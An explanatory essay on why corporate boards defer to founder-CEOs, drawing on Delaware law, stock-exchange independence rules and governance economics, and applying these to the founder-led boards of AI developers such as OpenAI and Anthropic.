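# Why boards defer to founder-CEOs, and how the problem appears at AI companies

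## What is a board for, and what makes a director independent?

A board of directors is the small group that holds final authority inside a corporation. Shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive officer (CEO), evaluate the CEO's work and replace the CEO when they think it necessary. This supervision is often weak when the CEO also helped found the company (a founder-CEO). The directors may owe their seats to the founder, lack the votes to overrule the founder, or believe nobody else could run the business. Scholars of corporate governance have studied such deference at ordinary companies for decades. It now matters at the leading AI developers too, because founders still run OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX (which contains the AI developer xAI), Meta and Google DeepMind.

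Most of the relevant rules are American, and many come from Delaware, the state where most large American companies, including OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic, are incorporated.

### What the board decides

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages a corporation's business or directs the people who manage it. At any sizable company, directors meet a few times a year and full-time managers run the business day to day. The board keeps the large decisions. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, includes among these long-term plans, strategy, and the hiring and firing of executives. Directors also approve the issue of new shares and must agree to a merger before shareholders vote on it. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* requires a committee of independent directors to set the CEO's goals, measure the CEO's performance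 against them and set the CEO's pay. Management decides on product design, engineering, staffing and everyday contracts unless the board reserves a decision for itself. At an AI company, releasing a new model is by default management's decision.

Directors' own view of the job has not always matched the legal one. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, report a survey from the early 1990s in which 75 percent of directors said they set strategy and overall direction. Only 45 percent said they monitored top management, and 26 percent said they hired and fired its members. Only about 4 percent of those directors were American, and boards had been dismissing chief executives more often by the time the paper was written, so the figures probably understate how actively today's boards oversee management.

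Monitoring also has a practical limit. Directors have to find out how well the CEO is doing and act on what they learn, but most of what they know about the company comes from the CEO and the CEO's staff. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on officers' reports. Adams and colleagues doubt that a board could detect managerial wrongdoing directly, and expect it to depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes journalists.

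### What directors owe the company

Each director has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the interest of the company rather than their own or the chief executive's. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing and, as *The Delaware Way* notes, unreasonable steps by directors to keep their seats. The duty of care requires directors to read the important information critically and get outside advice when a decision needs it.

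Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. A director breaches it only through gross negligence, and even then a company's charter may free directors from paying damages. Under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and made it carefully and in good faith.

Directors can breach the duty of loyalty by not watching at all. In 2015, the Texas ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued, alleging that managers had seen positive tests for the bacterium since 2013 while the board had no committee, schedule or reporting rule for food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) wrote that directors must try in good faith to set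 up a board-level reporting system, and that the court was not judging how well such a system worked. This standard is easy to meet. A director who reads the founder's slides, asks a few questions and votes yes has usually broken no duty, so fiduciary law by itself does little to stop a board from deferring.

### What counts as independent

An "independent director" can mean someone who meets a stock exchange's checklist, someone a court would trust to judge a particular matter impartially, or someone who can and will oppose the chief executive. The first two meanings concern formal independence, the lack of disqualifying job, family and business ties. The third is practical independence, which no rule measures directly.

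The NYSE requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The board itself must find that a director has no material relationship with the company, and some ties disqualify a director automatically. A director is not independent if, in the past three years, they worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, apart from director's fees. Certain jobs held by close relatives and certain payments to them also disqualify a director, as do ties to the auditor. So do payments between the company and the director's employer that exceed $1 million or 2 percent of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. None of the automatic bars covers friendship, gratitude or admiration. Owning a lot of stock does not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management.

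Delaware judges do weigh such things, and they assess independence separately for each director and each decision. The issue usually comes up when a shareholder wants to sue an executive on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether to sue, and the shareholder can bypass it only by giving reason to doubt that a majority of the directors would vote impartially. The Blue Bell case depended on whether one director, W.J. Rankin, was independent. According to the complaint, Rankin had started as administrative assistant to the CEO's father, risen to chief financial officer, and retired in 2014, and the CEO's family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. The lower court thought Rankin independent anyway, since he had once voted against the CEO on a question of board structure. Strine disagreed, reasoning that suing someone is a much more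 serious step than voting against them.

It is hard to predict how far judges will take the inquiry. *The Delaware Courts' Evolving View of Director Independence* (2022), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes one case in which co-owning a private plane with the controlling shareholder was enough to cast doubt on a director's independence, and another in which a director's glowing praise of the controlling shareholder counted against him. In a 2021 case about Facebook, now Meta, a shareholder argued that two directors, Peter Thiel and Reed Hastings, had a "founder bias" in favour of Mark Zuckerberg. But the Delaware Supreme Court said that such a bias, even if real, would not necessarily disqualify directors who acted in good faith. A director can therefore hold a general belief that founders should get their way, which is close to deference, and still be formally independent.

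Delaware's legislature has since made the courts give more weight to the exchanges' independence criteria. Under a 2025 amendment to the Delaware Code, judges reviewing a conflicted deal presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the exchange's criteria and the director is not a party to the deal. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption, and nomination by an interested person is not enough on its own. The state's Supreme Court upheld the amended section on February 27, 2026, as Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*.

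A director can be formally independent but far from independent in practice. Suppose a founder-CEO invites Ruth Adler, a retired software executive, onto the board of a listed company. Neither Adler nor anyone in her family has ever worked there. She receives $300,000 a year in director's fees and owns $20 million of the stock, neither of which automatically disqualifies her under NYSE rules. Her fellow directors find no material relationship, so she qualifies as independent. But the founder gave Adler her first senior job, twenty-five years ago at another firm, and has since recommended her for two other boards. Everything she knows about the company comes from presentations prepared by the founder's staff. She thinks the share price would fall by a third if the founder left, which would cost her more than twenty years of fees. When a colleague suggests looking for a successor, Adler changes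 the subject. A court might or might not call her independent, depending on what a shareholder could prove about the old job, but in practice she will not oppose the founder.

Whole boards can also give in to a chief executive. In February 2016, according to the complaint in *Marchand*, Blue Bell's directors voted to separate the roles of chair and chief executive, both held by Paul Kruse. After Kruse threatened to resign as CEO, the directors voted again and restored both roles to him, with only Rankin and one other director against.

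### Who elects the directors

In the simplest company, every share carries one vote, the shareholders elect the whole board, and those with a majority of the votes can remove any director without giving a reason. But the sitting board usually picks the candidates, through a nominating committee that the NYSE requires to consist of independent directors. A CEO whom those directors admire is likely to have some influence over the list.

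A company's charter can change most of this. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack, often including the right to choose a director. Under the Delaware Code, only the holders of those shares can remove that director without cause. A charter may also give some directors more votes than others. The fund that rescued Blue Bell after the recall got one seat on its eleven-member board, and that seat carried five of the fifteen votes. The fund's director made the proposal to split Kruse's two posts.

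A founder who sells preferred shares may therefore also be giving investors seats on the board. Emily Cox Pahnke, who studies private company boards at the University of Washington, calls this step irrevocable in the Foster School of Business' *Behind Closed Doors*. She says founders who need money grant seats early and do not get them back. Investors' directors can check a founder's power, but they have their own aims, since a venture fund often needs its return within a few years.

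Multi-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others or different voting rights, usually favours the founder. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *x* of all the shares has a majority of the votes when 10*x* > 1 − *x*, which means owning just over 9 percent of the company. The founder can therefore sell 90 percent of the company and still elect the board. Anthropic instead uses a special class of stock to let a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elect directors.

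The NYSE treats a business as a controlled company when one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for nominations and pay, though its audit committee must still be independent. Nasdaq has a similar exemption. Much of the checklist is therefore optional at the companies where one person's power over the board is greatest. A controlled company may keep a majority of independent directors anyway, but whoever holds the votes can remove them.

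Delaware's courts can find control at a smaller share of the votes than the exchanges do. In 2024 a judge held that Elon Musk controlled Tesla with about 22 percent of its votes, and cancelled his pay package, initially worth around $56 billion, because he had not shown it to be fair. The state's Supreme Court reversed the cancellation in December 2025 (O'Connell, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*), but did not decide whether Musk had been in control (Fenwick, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*). Under the 2025 amendment, which governs most later disputes, someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose a majority of the board needs at least a third of the votes plus managerial power to count as a controlling stockholder.

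### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Delaware's statute does not set how much weight each should get. Directors satisfy this duty if their balancing decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it.

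This gives directors more discretion than they would have at an ordinary company. The board of an AI developer could probably successfully defend a decision to hold back a profitable model on safety grounds by citing the public purpose. It could probably also defend releasing the same model by arguing that the returns and the benefit to users outweighed the risk.

Outsiders gain little from the PBC form. Directors owe the public no duty on account of the company's stated purpose, and a person harmed by the company's neglect of that purpose cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Only shareholders can, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A founder who controls the votes is unlikely to sue a friendly board. Charters, contracts and regulators can add other means of enforcement, but the PBC form does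 not provide them, so a great deal depends on who the directors are.

### The founder-CEO problem

A founder-CEO controls most of what directors learn about the company, and may also have chosen them, hold enough votes to remove them, and seem impossible to replace. Any one of these weakens the board's monitoring, and several often apply at once. Even a board with clear legal power to dismiss a founder may be unable to make the decision last, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Deference can be reasonable, though, because directors who have watched a founder be right for ten years have some reason to keep trusting the founder's judgment. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether directors agree with a founder or are just giving in.

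Much of what researchers know about founders and their boards comes from young, small companies. The AI companies are no longer small, but the terms that determine who controls them mostly date from their early years or derive from bargains made then. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of its commercial company. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and set up its trust about two years later. Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares predate Meta's 2012 stock-market listing, and DeepMind's founders accepted a parent company when they sold to Google in 2014.

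## Why does theory predict that a successful CEO will get a weaker board?

Chief executives usually have some say over who joins the board that supervises them, yet boards do sometimes dismiss them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, built a mathematical model to explain how both can be true. In the model, the directors and the CEO bargain, openly or tacitly, over who fills empty seats, and a CEO who looks better than any likely successor gets more of what they want. The directors end up watching a successful CEO less closely, even though they are neither corrupt nor lazy and want the company to do well.

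### How good results lead to a friendlier board

In the two-period model that Adams and colleagues describe, nobody knows at the start how able the CEO is, including the CEO. Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, makes the same assumption in a later model. He argues that much of a CEO's ability lies in how well the person fits the particular job, and that the board and the CEO are about equally unsure of that fit beforehand.

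The company then earns its first profits under this CEO. Profits depend on luck as well as skill, so the directors move their estimate of the CEO's ability only part of the way towards the level these profits suggest. The more evidence they already have, the less a new result changes their estimate.

If the revised estimate is poor, the directors can replace the CEO at once. If they keep the CEO, the two sides bargain over salary and over who joins the board. The CEO enjoys being in charge, which no contract can make up for, and so wants directors who won't look too hard for reasons to end it. The directors would rather stay independent, which in this model means something close to practical independence, or how willing they are to check on the CEO. How much they have to concede depends on the gap between the CEO's estimated ability and a successor's. A CEO who looks no better than the other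 candidates has no bargaining power, because the directors can hire one of them instead, but if the CEO looks far better, the directors have a lot to lose if bargaining fails.

Directors who have to offer a valued CEO something tend to concede board seats before money. If the board already has the degree of independence that suits them best, a small move away from it does them little harm. For example, if the loss is the square of the move, a move of 0.1 produces a loss of 0.01, while an extra 0.1 of salary costs the full 0.1. Directors therefore lose less by accepting a sympathetic new colleague than by giving the CEO a raise, though the CEO may get some of both.

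After the bargain, the board decides whether to investigate the CEO further. Investigating takes time and effort, but it gives the directors one more piece of evidence about the CEO's ability, and they can still replace the CEO if that evidence is unfavorable. A friendlier board is less likely to investigate. Profits in the second period then depend on the ability of whoever is CEO.

The theory predicts that good performance will lead to a less independent board, and that poor performance will leave the CEO open to dismissal. Independence should also decline with tenure, because most CEOs who last kept the job through their results, and each vacancy on the board gives them another chance to bargain. A growing share of the board will then be co-opted directors, who joined after the CEO took office. CEO turnover should respond more strongly to bad news at companies with independent boards,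 because those boards look for bad news more often.

The studies that Adams and colleagues review fit this account fairly well. Boone and co-authors found that boards were less independent where the CEO had served longer and owned more of the stock. Boards were more independent where outside directors owned more stock, or where reputable venture investors and a reputable investment bank had backed the company. Baker and Gompers also found that boards had fewer outsiders where the CEO had more bargaining power. However, their estimate for CEO tenure had the opposite sign from the model's prediction and was statistically insignificant. Ryan and Wiggins found that pay depended less on the share price for CEOs with more control over their boards.

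None of this establishes the cause. A CEO who has held the job for fifteen years may have a friendly board because of good results or just because there was time to make friends. A CEO with a large shareholding can bargain with votes as well as a record.

The model also makes it harder to tell whether independent boards are better for companies. If success produces weak boards, many successful companies will have them, and a simple comparison could make weak boards look harmless or even useful. Hermalin and Weisbach (2001), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, surveyed the evidence and found no relation between a board's composition and the company's performance, though composition was related to what boards decided, including whether they replaced the CEO. Performance may depend little on who the directors are, or the benefits of independence may be hidden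 because struggling companies are the ones that add independent directors.

### When does a board stop looking?

The numerical example below illustrates the directors' decision, using arbitrary units and a simplified version of the formula in Hermalin's model.

Let *m* be the CEO's estimated advantage over a successor. If the directors don't investigate, they keep the CEO and expect to be *m* better off than with a successor. If they do investigate, they will arrive at a revised estimate, which could be higher or lower than *m*. Let *s* be the standard deviation of that revised estimate, a measure of how far an investigation is likely to change their minds. They will keep the CEO if the revised estimate is above zero and hire the successor if it is below. An investigation therefore pays off only when it turns up news bad enough to change the decision. On average, the gain is

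*s*·φ(*m*/*s*) − *m*·Φ(−*m*/*s*)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Φ(−*m*/*s*) is the chance that the investigation will go against the CEO. With *s* = 1, and an investigation that costs 0.1, the results are as follows.

| CEO's estimated advantage (*m*) | Chance that investigating would favour a successor | Average gain from investigating | Worth a cost of 0.1? |
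|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | Yes |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | No |
| 2 | 2% | 0.008 | No |

At *m* = 0 the directors have no idea whether the CEO or a successor would do better, and finding out is worth four times what it costs. At *m* = 1 they have about a one-in-six chance of finding that the successor is better, and switching would then gain them about half a unit on average. Finding out is therefore worth about one-sixth of a half, or 0.083, which is less than its cost of 0.1, so they stop checking. The break-even point is at about *m* = 0.9.

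A board that stops investigating its CEO at *m* = 1 has correctly calculated that it has no reason to continue, but it will still keep the wrong person fairly often. About 16 percent of CEOs with that estimated advantage would lose their jobs if their boards investigated.

Confidence in the estimate reduces the gain from investigating, much as a high estimate does. If a CEO's advantage is only 0.5 and *s* = 1, an investigation gains about 0.20 and is worth making. If the directors have watched this person for ten years and think they have little left to learn, *s* might be 0.5, and the gain drops to about 0.04. A small *s* can also mean that the investigation would be poor. Directors who can only ask the CEO's own staff for information may reasonably expect the answers to change nothing, and so not ask.

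In Hermalin's full model, the directors choose how hard to look, not just whether to look. They increase their effort until the burden of doing a little more equals the benefit to them. In that benefit, the gain above counts in proportion to how much they care about profits relative to their own effort. Hermalin calls this weight the board's diligence or independence. He expects it to be lower when more directors are managers, when directors are busy, when they hope for seats on other boards and do not want a reputation for making trouble, and when they have personal ties to the CEO.

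Tougher directors can make up for a high *m*, but only up to a point. To get as much effort at *m* = 1 as at *m* = 0, a company would need directors who put nearly five times as much weight on profits. At *m* = 2, the weight would have to be almost fifty times as much. Replacing one or two of a founder's friends with strangers may therefore change less than expected if the strangers also believe the founder is exceptional.

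### How a founder can become hard to replace without better results

*m* can rise without any improvement in results, because it measures how much better off the company would be with the CEO than with a successor, including the losses a change would cause. If a founder is exactly as able as the best outside candidate, *m* is 0 on ability alone, and the board should investigate. But suppose that several senior engineers would leave with the founder, that the largest customer deals only with the founder, and that a search would leave the company without clear direction for nine months. If those losses add up to 1, *m* is 1 and the board stops investigating.

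Hermalin builds a milder version of this into his model by assuming that the average replacement is no better than the current CEO. A sudden dismissal leaves no time to prepare a successor, a caretaker may be unable to start anything new, and the change itself is disruptive. Each of these problems is likely to be worse when the departing CEO founded the company, recruited its senior staff and raised its money.

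A founder can become harder to replace, on purpose or not. Keeping important relationships personal, or never letting a deputy become a plausible heir, makes any successor look worse. Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, show that CEOs may also be able to entrench themselves by picking "complex" projects, which they understand much better than the board does. At a company built around difficult technology, the founder may have that advantage without seeking it.

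The Blue Bell board's reversal when Paul Kruse threatened to resign looks like a bargain of this kind. The directors probably thought that losing him during a crisis would be worse than keeping him on his own terms. Recent results are unlikely to have been his main source of bargaining power so soon after the listeria recall.

Uncertainty about the successor also matters. An outside candidate is riskier than someone the board knows. In Hermalin's model, that risk makes an outsider more attractive to a diligent board, because it can keep an outsider who turns out well and dismiss one who doesn't. A board that seldom monitors benefits little from that option. By the same reasoning, directors who habitually defer to a founder will see less value in an unknown successor than more active directors would, which gives them another reason to keep deferring.

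Directors may also weigh personal drawbacks of firing a CEO that shareholders don't share. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) estimated how large such drawbacks would have to be to explain how seldom boards force CEOs out. The average board behaved as if replacing the CEO would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of that to entrenchment, which the Wharton School's online journal, Knowledge at Wharton, explains as drawbacks that directors feel but shareholders do not, such as the strain of dismissing someone they know personally. In Taylor's model, removing this perceived cost would raise shareholder value by 3 percent, other things being equal.

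Taylor inferred the $200 million from the low rate of dismissals, so if boards have some good reason for patience that his model leaves out, his estimate will include it as reluctance. His figures also describe an average CEO, not founders in particular. Still, they are a reason to doubt that boards keep CEOs only when doing so is better for shareholders. In the worked example, directors who treat their own discomfort as a cost of 1 may behave exactly like directors facing a real disruption cost of 1. In the first case, shareholders lose a gain of 0.40 to save 0.1.

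### Why owners might prefer a friendly board

In Hermalin and Weisbach's account, directors give up some of the board's independence to keep a good CEO. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) argue that shareholders may want a less independent board from the outset, because directors advise the CEO as well as monitor them. Directors need to know what the CEO knows to give good advice, but the same information also helps them monitor more effectively. A CEO who expects a tough board to use the information against them has a reason to withhold it, which would make the board's advice worse.

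Suppose a founder wants to buy a smaller company and knows that two of its main customers are unhappy. One director has handled a purchase like this before. If the founder told the board about the customers, the director's advice would be worth 10 to the company and 4 to the founder, but the founder would lose 8 if the board overruled the plan. These numbers are again only illustrative. A friendly board that heard the whole story would overrule the plan one time in four. By being candid, the founder would lose 2 on average but gain 4 from the advice, and so would tell the board. An independent board would overrule the plan three times in four. The average loss would then be 6, so the founder would keep quiet about the customers.

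Now suppose that an informed board saves the company 6 each time it overrules a bad plan. The friendly board is worth 10 for its advice plus 1.5 for its monitoring, or 11.5. The independent board would be worth 14.5 if the founder confided in it, but the founder doesn't, so it contributes nothing in this example.

In this example, a board can also be too friendly. A board that never overruled the founder would hear everything but be worth only 10. The best board for shareholders would overrule the founder just under half the time and be worth almost 13. If it were any tougher, the founder would stop talking to it. So the argument favours a board that the CEO trusts over one that the CEO fears, but it doesn't support a board that always agrees.

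The prediction also depends on the CEO being the directors' main source of information. If they could learn about the unhappy customers from the finance staff or an outside adviser, the founder would gain less by keeping quiet, and a tougher board would lose less from that silence. Companies can also reduce the problem by having separate boards for advising and monitoring, as many in continental Europe do, so that the CEO can take advice from people who don't decide whether to dismiss them. Adams and Ferreira use their model to compare that system with the single board.

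Another argument for weak boards is that they can encourage the CEO to put in more effort. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a CEO can do demanding work that makes the company's strategy more likely to succeed, but an opportunity that needs a new CEO may come up later. A strong board can then use the threat of replacement to push down the current CEO's pay, even if the CEO did the work. Since the CEO expects this, the work isn't worth doing. A weak board can replace the CEO only when the new opportunity is clearly better than keeping them, so doing the work protects the CEO, which gives them a reason to do it. This might matter for a founder deciding whether to spend years on something that has no value at any other company. In Hermalin's model, by contrast, a more diligent board gets more effort out of the CEO, who works harder to make a good impression.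 Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the CEO worries more about looking weak or about losing the reward for good work.

Baldenius and colleagues argue that a powerful CEO may want more monitors on the board than shareholders would choose, although both sides of this debate tend to assume that such a CEO will always want fewer. In their model, some directors are monitors, who are good at uncovering what the CEO already knows, and others are good at finding out new things. The CEO wants to invest more than is good for shareholders. A board with plenty of new information of its own has good reason to make the investment decision itself, while a board made up mostly of monitors has less to add and is more willing to leave the decision to the CEO. A CEO with a strong enough taste for expansion may therefore accept more scrutiny in order to keep the decision.

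So a board full of auditors and former regulators doesn't prove that the CEO is weak. Baldenius and colleagues conclude that laws which push boards towards monitoring, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, could do harm at the companies where the CEO's interests are furthest from the shareholders'. Their result depends on a sharp division between the two kinds of director, and many real directors do both jobs, but it is still a reason to be wary of judging a board's strength by its members' job titles.

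### When is it rational to defer?

If directors are right that a successor would do worse than the founder, investigating every quarter would waste the board's effort and might also lose it the founder's trust. Hermalin and Weisbach show how a board could come to investigate less without anyone neglecting their duty, and Adams and Ferreira show how shareholders could even welcome this.

But *m* compares the founder with a successor, so good results should raise it only if a successor would have done worse. In a booming market, a company would grow under almost any CEO, and its board can't observe how much it would have grown under someone else. Directors who credit the founder with growth caused by the boom will overestimate *m* and monitor too little, even though the rest of their reasoning is correct.

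The models also measure success by the company's value, so harm to people outside the company counts only to the extent that the company ends up paying for it. By that measure, a board could rationally defer to a founder whose decisions were bad for everyone outside the company.

In both models, directors also draw the right conclusions from what they see. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, results are a noisy but unbiased measure of the CEO's ability. In Adams and Ferreira's, the CEO can withhold information, but the directors understand why and allow for it. Some attempts to impress a board are therefore harmless. When Hermalin lets the CEO work harder to improve the evidence, the directors know how much extra effort to expect and subtract its effect, so they aren't misled.

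Directors can't make that correction when only the CEO knows how good a project is. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and co-authors in which the board sees how a project turns out but not how promising it was at the start. A CEO who would lose the job by doing nothing will start some projects that are likely to lose money. The board may accept this because it learns about the CEO from the outcomes. But it learns from them only if good and bad CEOs tend to produce different outcomes while the board is watching.

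Rare disasters violate that condition. Suppose a founder's strategy brings in an extra 1 every year, except that each year there is a 2 percent chance of a disaster that costs 100 instead. On average the strategy loses about 1 a year, but it has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster. During those years, the accounts will look exactly like those of a founder who earns the extra 1 through skill. A board using the ordinary model will raise its estimate of the founder's skill after each year without a disaster and monitor a little less, even though the risk of disaster has not changed.

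Directors who considered this possibility would learn much less from the good years. If they began by thinking that skill and hidden risk were equally likely explanations, ten years without a disaster should lower their estimate of the chance of hidden risk only from 50 percent to about 45 percent. Revenue and user numbers at an AI developer are similarly weak evidence, since they can grow for years whether or not the company is running a small risk of a very large accident.

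A board in this position has a reason to investigate that does not depend on *m*, because if it finds a hazard, it can order the company to fix it and leave the CEO in place. If Blue Bell's directors had asked for the listeria results that managers allegedly already had, they could have ordered a clean-up of the plants, however highly they thought of Kruse. Hermalin and Weisbach's model leaves out this reason. Its directors look for more evidence only to decide whether to replace the CEO, so evidence that could not change that decision has no value to them.

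## What keeps individual directors from challenging a founder?

Hermalin and Weisbach's model treats the board as one person. On a real board, an individual director has to raise a doubt, usually in front of the founder and several colleagues who haven't mentioned it. Some directors never have doubts, because they trust the person who brought them in or have seen only what management chose to show them, while others have doubts but keep quiet. Researchers have studied most of these obstacles, nearly always at listed companies. They have more trouble showing that a friendly board protects the CEO, because a good CEO may end up with a friendly board anyway.

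### Directors who arrive after the CEO

Directors who joined under the current CEO may feel some loyalty to the CEO for approving their invitation. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures co-option as the share of directors who joined after the CEO took office. If a board of ten replaces one director a year, a CEO who has served five years has a co-option score of 0.5, even if every new director meets the stock exchange's independence requirements.

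The three economists calculated the score for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American listed companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69 percent of directors were independent by the usual definition, and 47 percent had joined under the current CEO. The two shares were almost unrelated across companies, with a correlation of −0.07. The longer a CEO served, the more co-option rose, while independence stayed near 69 percent, because new independent directors were replacing independent directors who predated the CEO.

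A CEO whose company's shares trail the market is normally more likely to lose the job. Coles and colleagues found that this link weakened by almost two-thirds when co-option rose one standard deviation above its average, from 47 to about 79 percent of the board. On a fully co-opted board, the link nearly disappeared. The same rise in co-option was associated with about 7 percent more pay for the CEO, or some $345,000 a year, but the CEO's wealth did not become more sensitive to the share price.

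| Outcome | When co-option is higher | When the usual independent share is higher | Effect of co-option in the 2002 test described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between poor returns and dismissal | Weaker | No clear difference | Weaker, on thin evidence |
| CEO pay | Higher | Slightly higher or no clear difference | Higher |
| CEO's exposure to the share price | Slightly lower or no clear difference | Lower | No clear difference |
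| Capital spending | Higher | Slightly lower | No clear difference |

Independent directors who had joined under the CEO showed the same pattern as co-opted directors as a whole. When more of a board's independent directors had joined before the CEO, the board was more likely to dismiss the CEO for poor returns and paid the CEO less. Directors who helped hire a CEO seem more willing to admit that the choice was a mistake than directors whom the CEO helped choose. This is a little surprising, since one might expect people to defend their own decisions.

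A CEO with ten good years behind them will have both a co-opted board and a record that justifies patience after one bad year, so co-option may not explain the board's patience. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for the CEO's tenure, which removes part of the problem. They also used a rule change the exchanges proposed in 2002, which would require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors, who necessarily joined under the sitting CEO, so a reform meant to strengthen boards also raised co-option.

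Co-option that rose for this reason was still associated with higher CEO pay. The dismissal result also suggested that co-option helps the CEO, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level, so chance alone would produce a result that strong nearly one time in ten. The test also assumes that the other governance reforms of 2002 affected companies that already had independent majorities in the same way as those that didn't. The evidence that co-option raises pay is therefore fairly good, but there is weaker evidence that it protects a CEO from dismissal.

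The study's measure of dismissal is also rough. Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so the study counts every CEO who left before age 60 as dismissed. This includes founders who quit at 45 to start something else and misses those whom the board forced out at 62.

The score is also less useful for founders. If a founder has been CEO since the company's first day, every director who joined later counts as co-opted, so the score stays at or near 1. The founder's college roommate counts the same as a director whom a hostile investor appointed under a contract. At a young company, it is more useful to know who had the right to fill each seat, which the score doesn't measure.

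### What changes over a long tenure

Co-option rises almost automatically as a CEO stays on. *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) has the longest data on a separate question, whether boards also become less independent in the formal sense. It uses about 87,700 yearly records of companies on the New York and American stock exchanges between 1918 and 2011, covering more than 16,000 CEOs. Many of the companies had several CEOs in that time, so the researchers could follow the same board from one CEO to the next.

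Board independence fell as a CEO's tenure lengthened, but only by 0.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, replacing one independent director with a non-independent one on a board of ten would take about 70 years. Graham, Kim and Leary (2020) describes the effect of tenure as "economically small". A board's initial independence mattered far more. In an earlier draft of the paper, *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (2017), a board that started 20 percentage points more independent than another was still about 8 points more independent twenty years later.

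This is consistent with what Coles and colleagues found, because the proportion of independent directors can stay the same while the individuals change. Graham and colleagues also had to define independence loosely. They counted directors as independent if they had never been an officer of the company and did not share the CEO's surname, so the CEO's lawyer or best friend would qualify.

The rate of decline varied widely among CEOs. Under the first CEO in a company's records, who was often a founder, independence fell by 0.36 percentage points a year, about four times the rate under later CEOs promoted from within. Even at that rate, a ten-member board would take nearly 28 years to lose one independent director. The decline was also faster under CEOs with good early results. When Graham and colleagues used only the part of a CEO's tenure explained by the company's performance relative to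 its industry, the decline was about one percentage point a year.

They then repeated the exercise with industry-wide profits, which no single CEO can take credit for, and found no relation with board structure. This is mild evidence against the worry that directors reward a founder for an industry boom. One missing correlation doesn't rule that mistake out, and profits could affect a board in ways other than through the CEO's tenure.

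Each extra year in the job also raised a CEO's chance of chairing the board by 2.2 percentage points. After the rules on independent majorities came in, the link between tenure and board independence disappeared and the link between tenure and chairing the board grew stronger, perhaps because CEOs had begun to bargain for the chair, which the rules still allowed. Departures of CEOs who had served more than nine years were only a little more than half as sensitive to share returns as those of other CEOs. This measure includes ordinary retirements, so it is even rougher than the age-60 rule.

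Share price reactions to CEOs' deaths help show whether such CEOs deserve their security. If a CEO's power comes only from being better than any successor, the share price should fall when the CEO dies. Graham and colleagues collected 336 cases of CEOs who died or left through serious illness. After the deaths, shares did 3 to 4 percentage points better if the CEO had been long-serving, had also chaired the board or had founded the company, which looks more like entrenchment than merit. The evidence on founders conflicts, though. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, whose study the draft cites, found that share prices fell after the deaths of founder-CEOs in general but rose after the deaths of old founder-CEOs.

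Nearly all of these data come from listed companies. The average CEO in the long sample had served six years and the average company had been in the sample for 21, so a founder running a six-year-old private company is far from typical. A listed company's daily share price shows directors how outsiders judge the CEO, while a private company has only occasional funding rounds. But a private company's board may include investors with large stakes and contractual rights to their seats. Directors of private companies might be more deferential or less, and we can't tell which from these studies.

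### What directors are shown

One result from Graham and colleagues conflicts with the bargaining theory. A CEO hired from outside should have the least power on arrival, but after such a hire the board becomes less independent, by 2.8 percentage points in the first year, and then regains most of that within about six years. The researchers' explanation is that a newcomer needs advice from people who know the company. Outside directors have a similar need for as long as they serve.

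Suppose a director spends 250 hours a year on the job, at a company whose 3,000 employees each work 1,800 hours. The employees work more than 21,000 hours for every hour she does. She has to rely on summaries, and the CEO and the CEO's staff decide what goes into them. The board can miss a problem even if nobody lies. An engineer's worry becomes a line in a team report, then a yellow square on a vice-president's dashboard, and may be green by the time the slides reach the directors.

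Formal independence can make this worse. Independent directors held about half the seats on American boards from the 1930s to the late 1970s and 75 percent by 2011, according to the 2017 draft. As company officers leave a board, the CEO may become the only director who works at the company every day. Officers who depend on the CEO for their jobs were unlikely to contradict the CEO in a meeting, but other directors could at least ask them what was going on.

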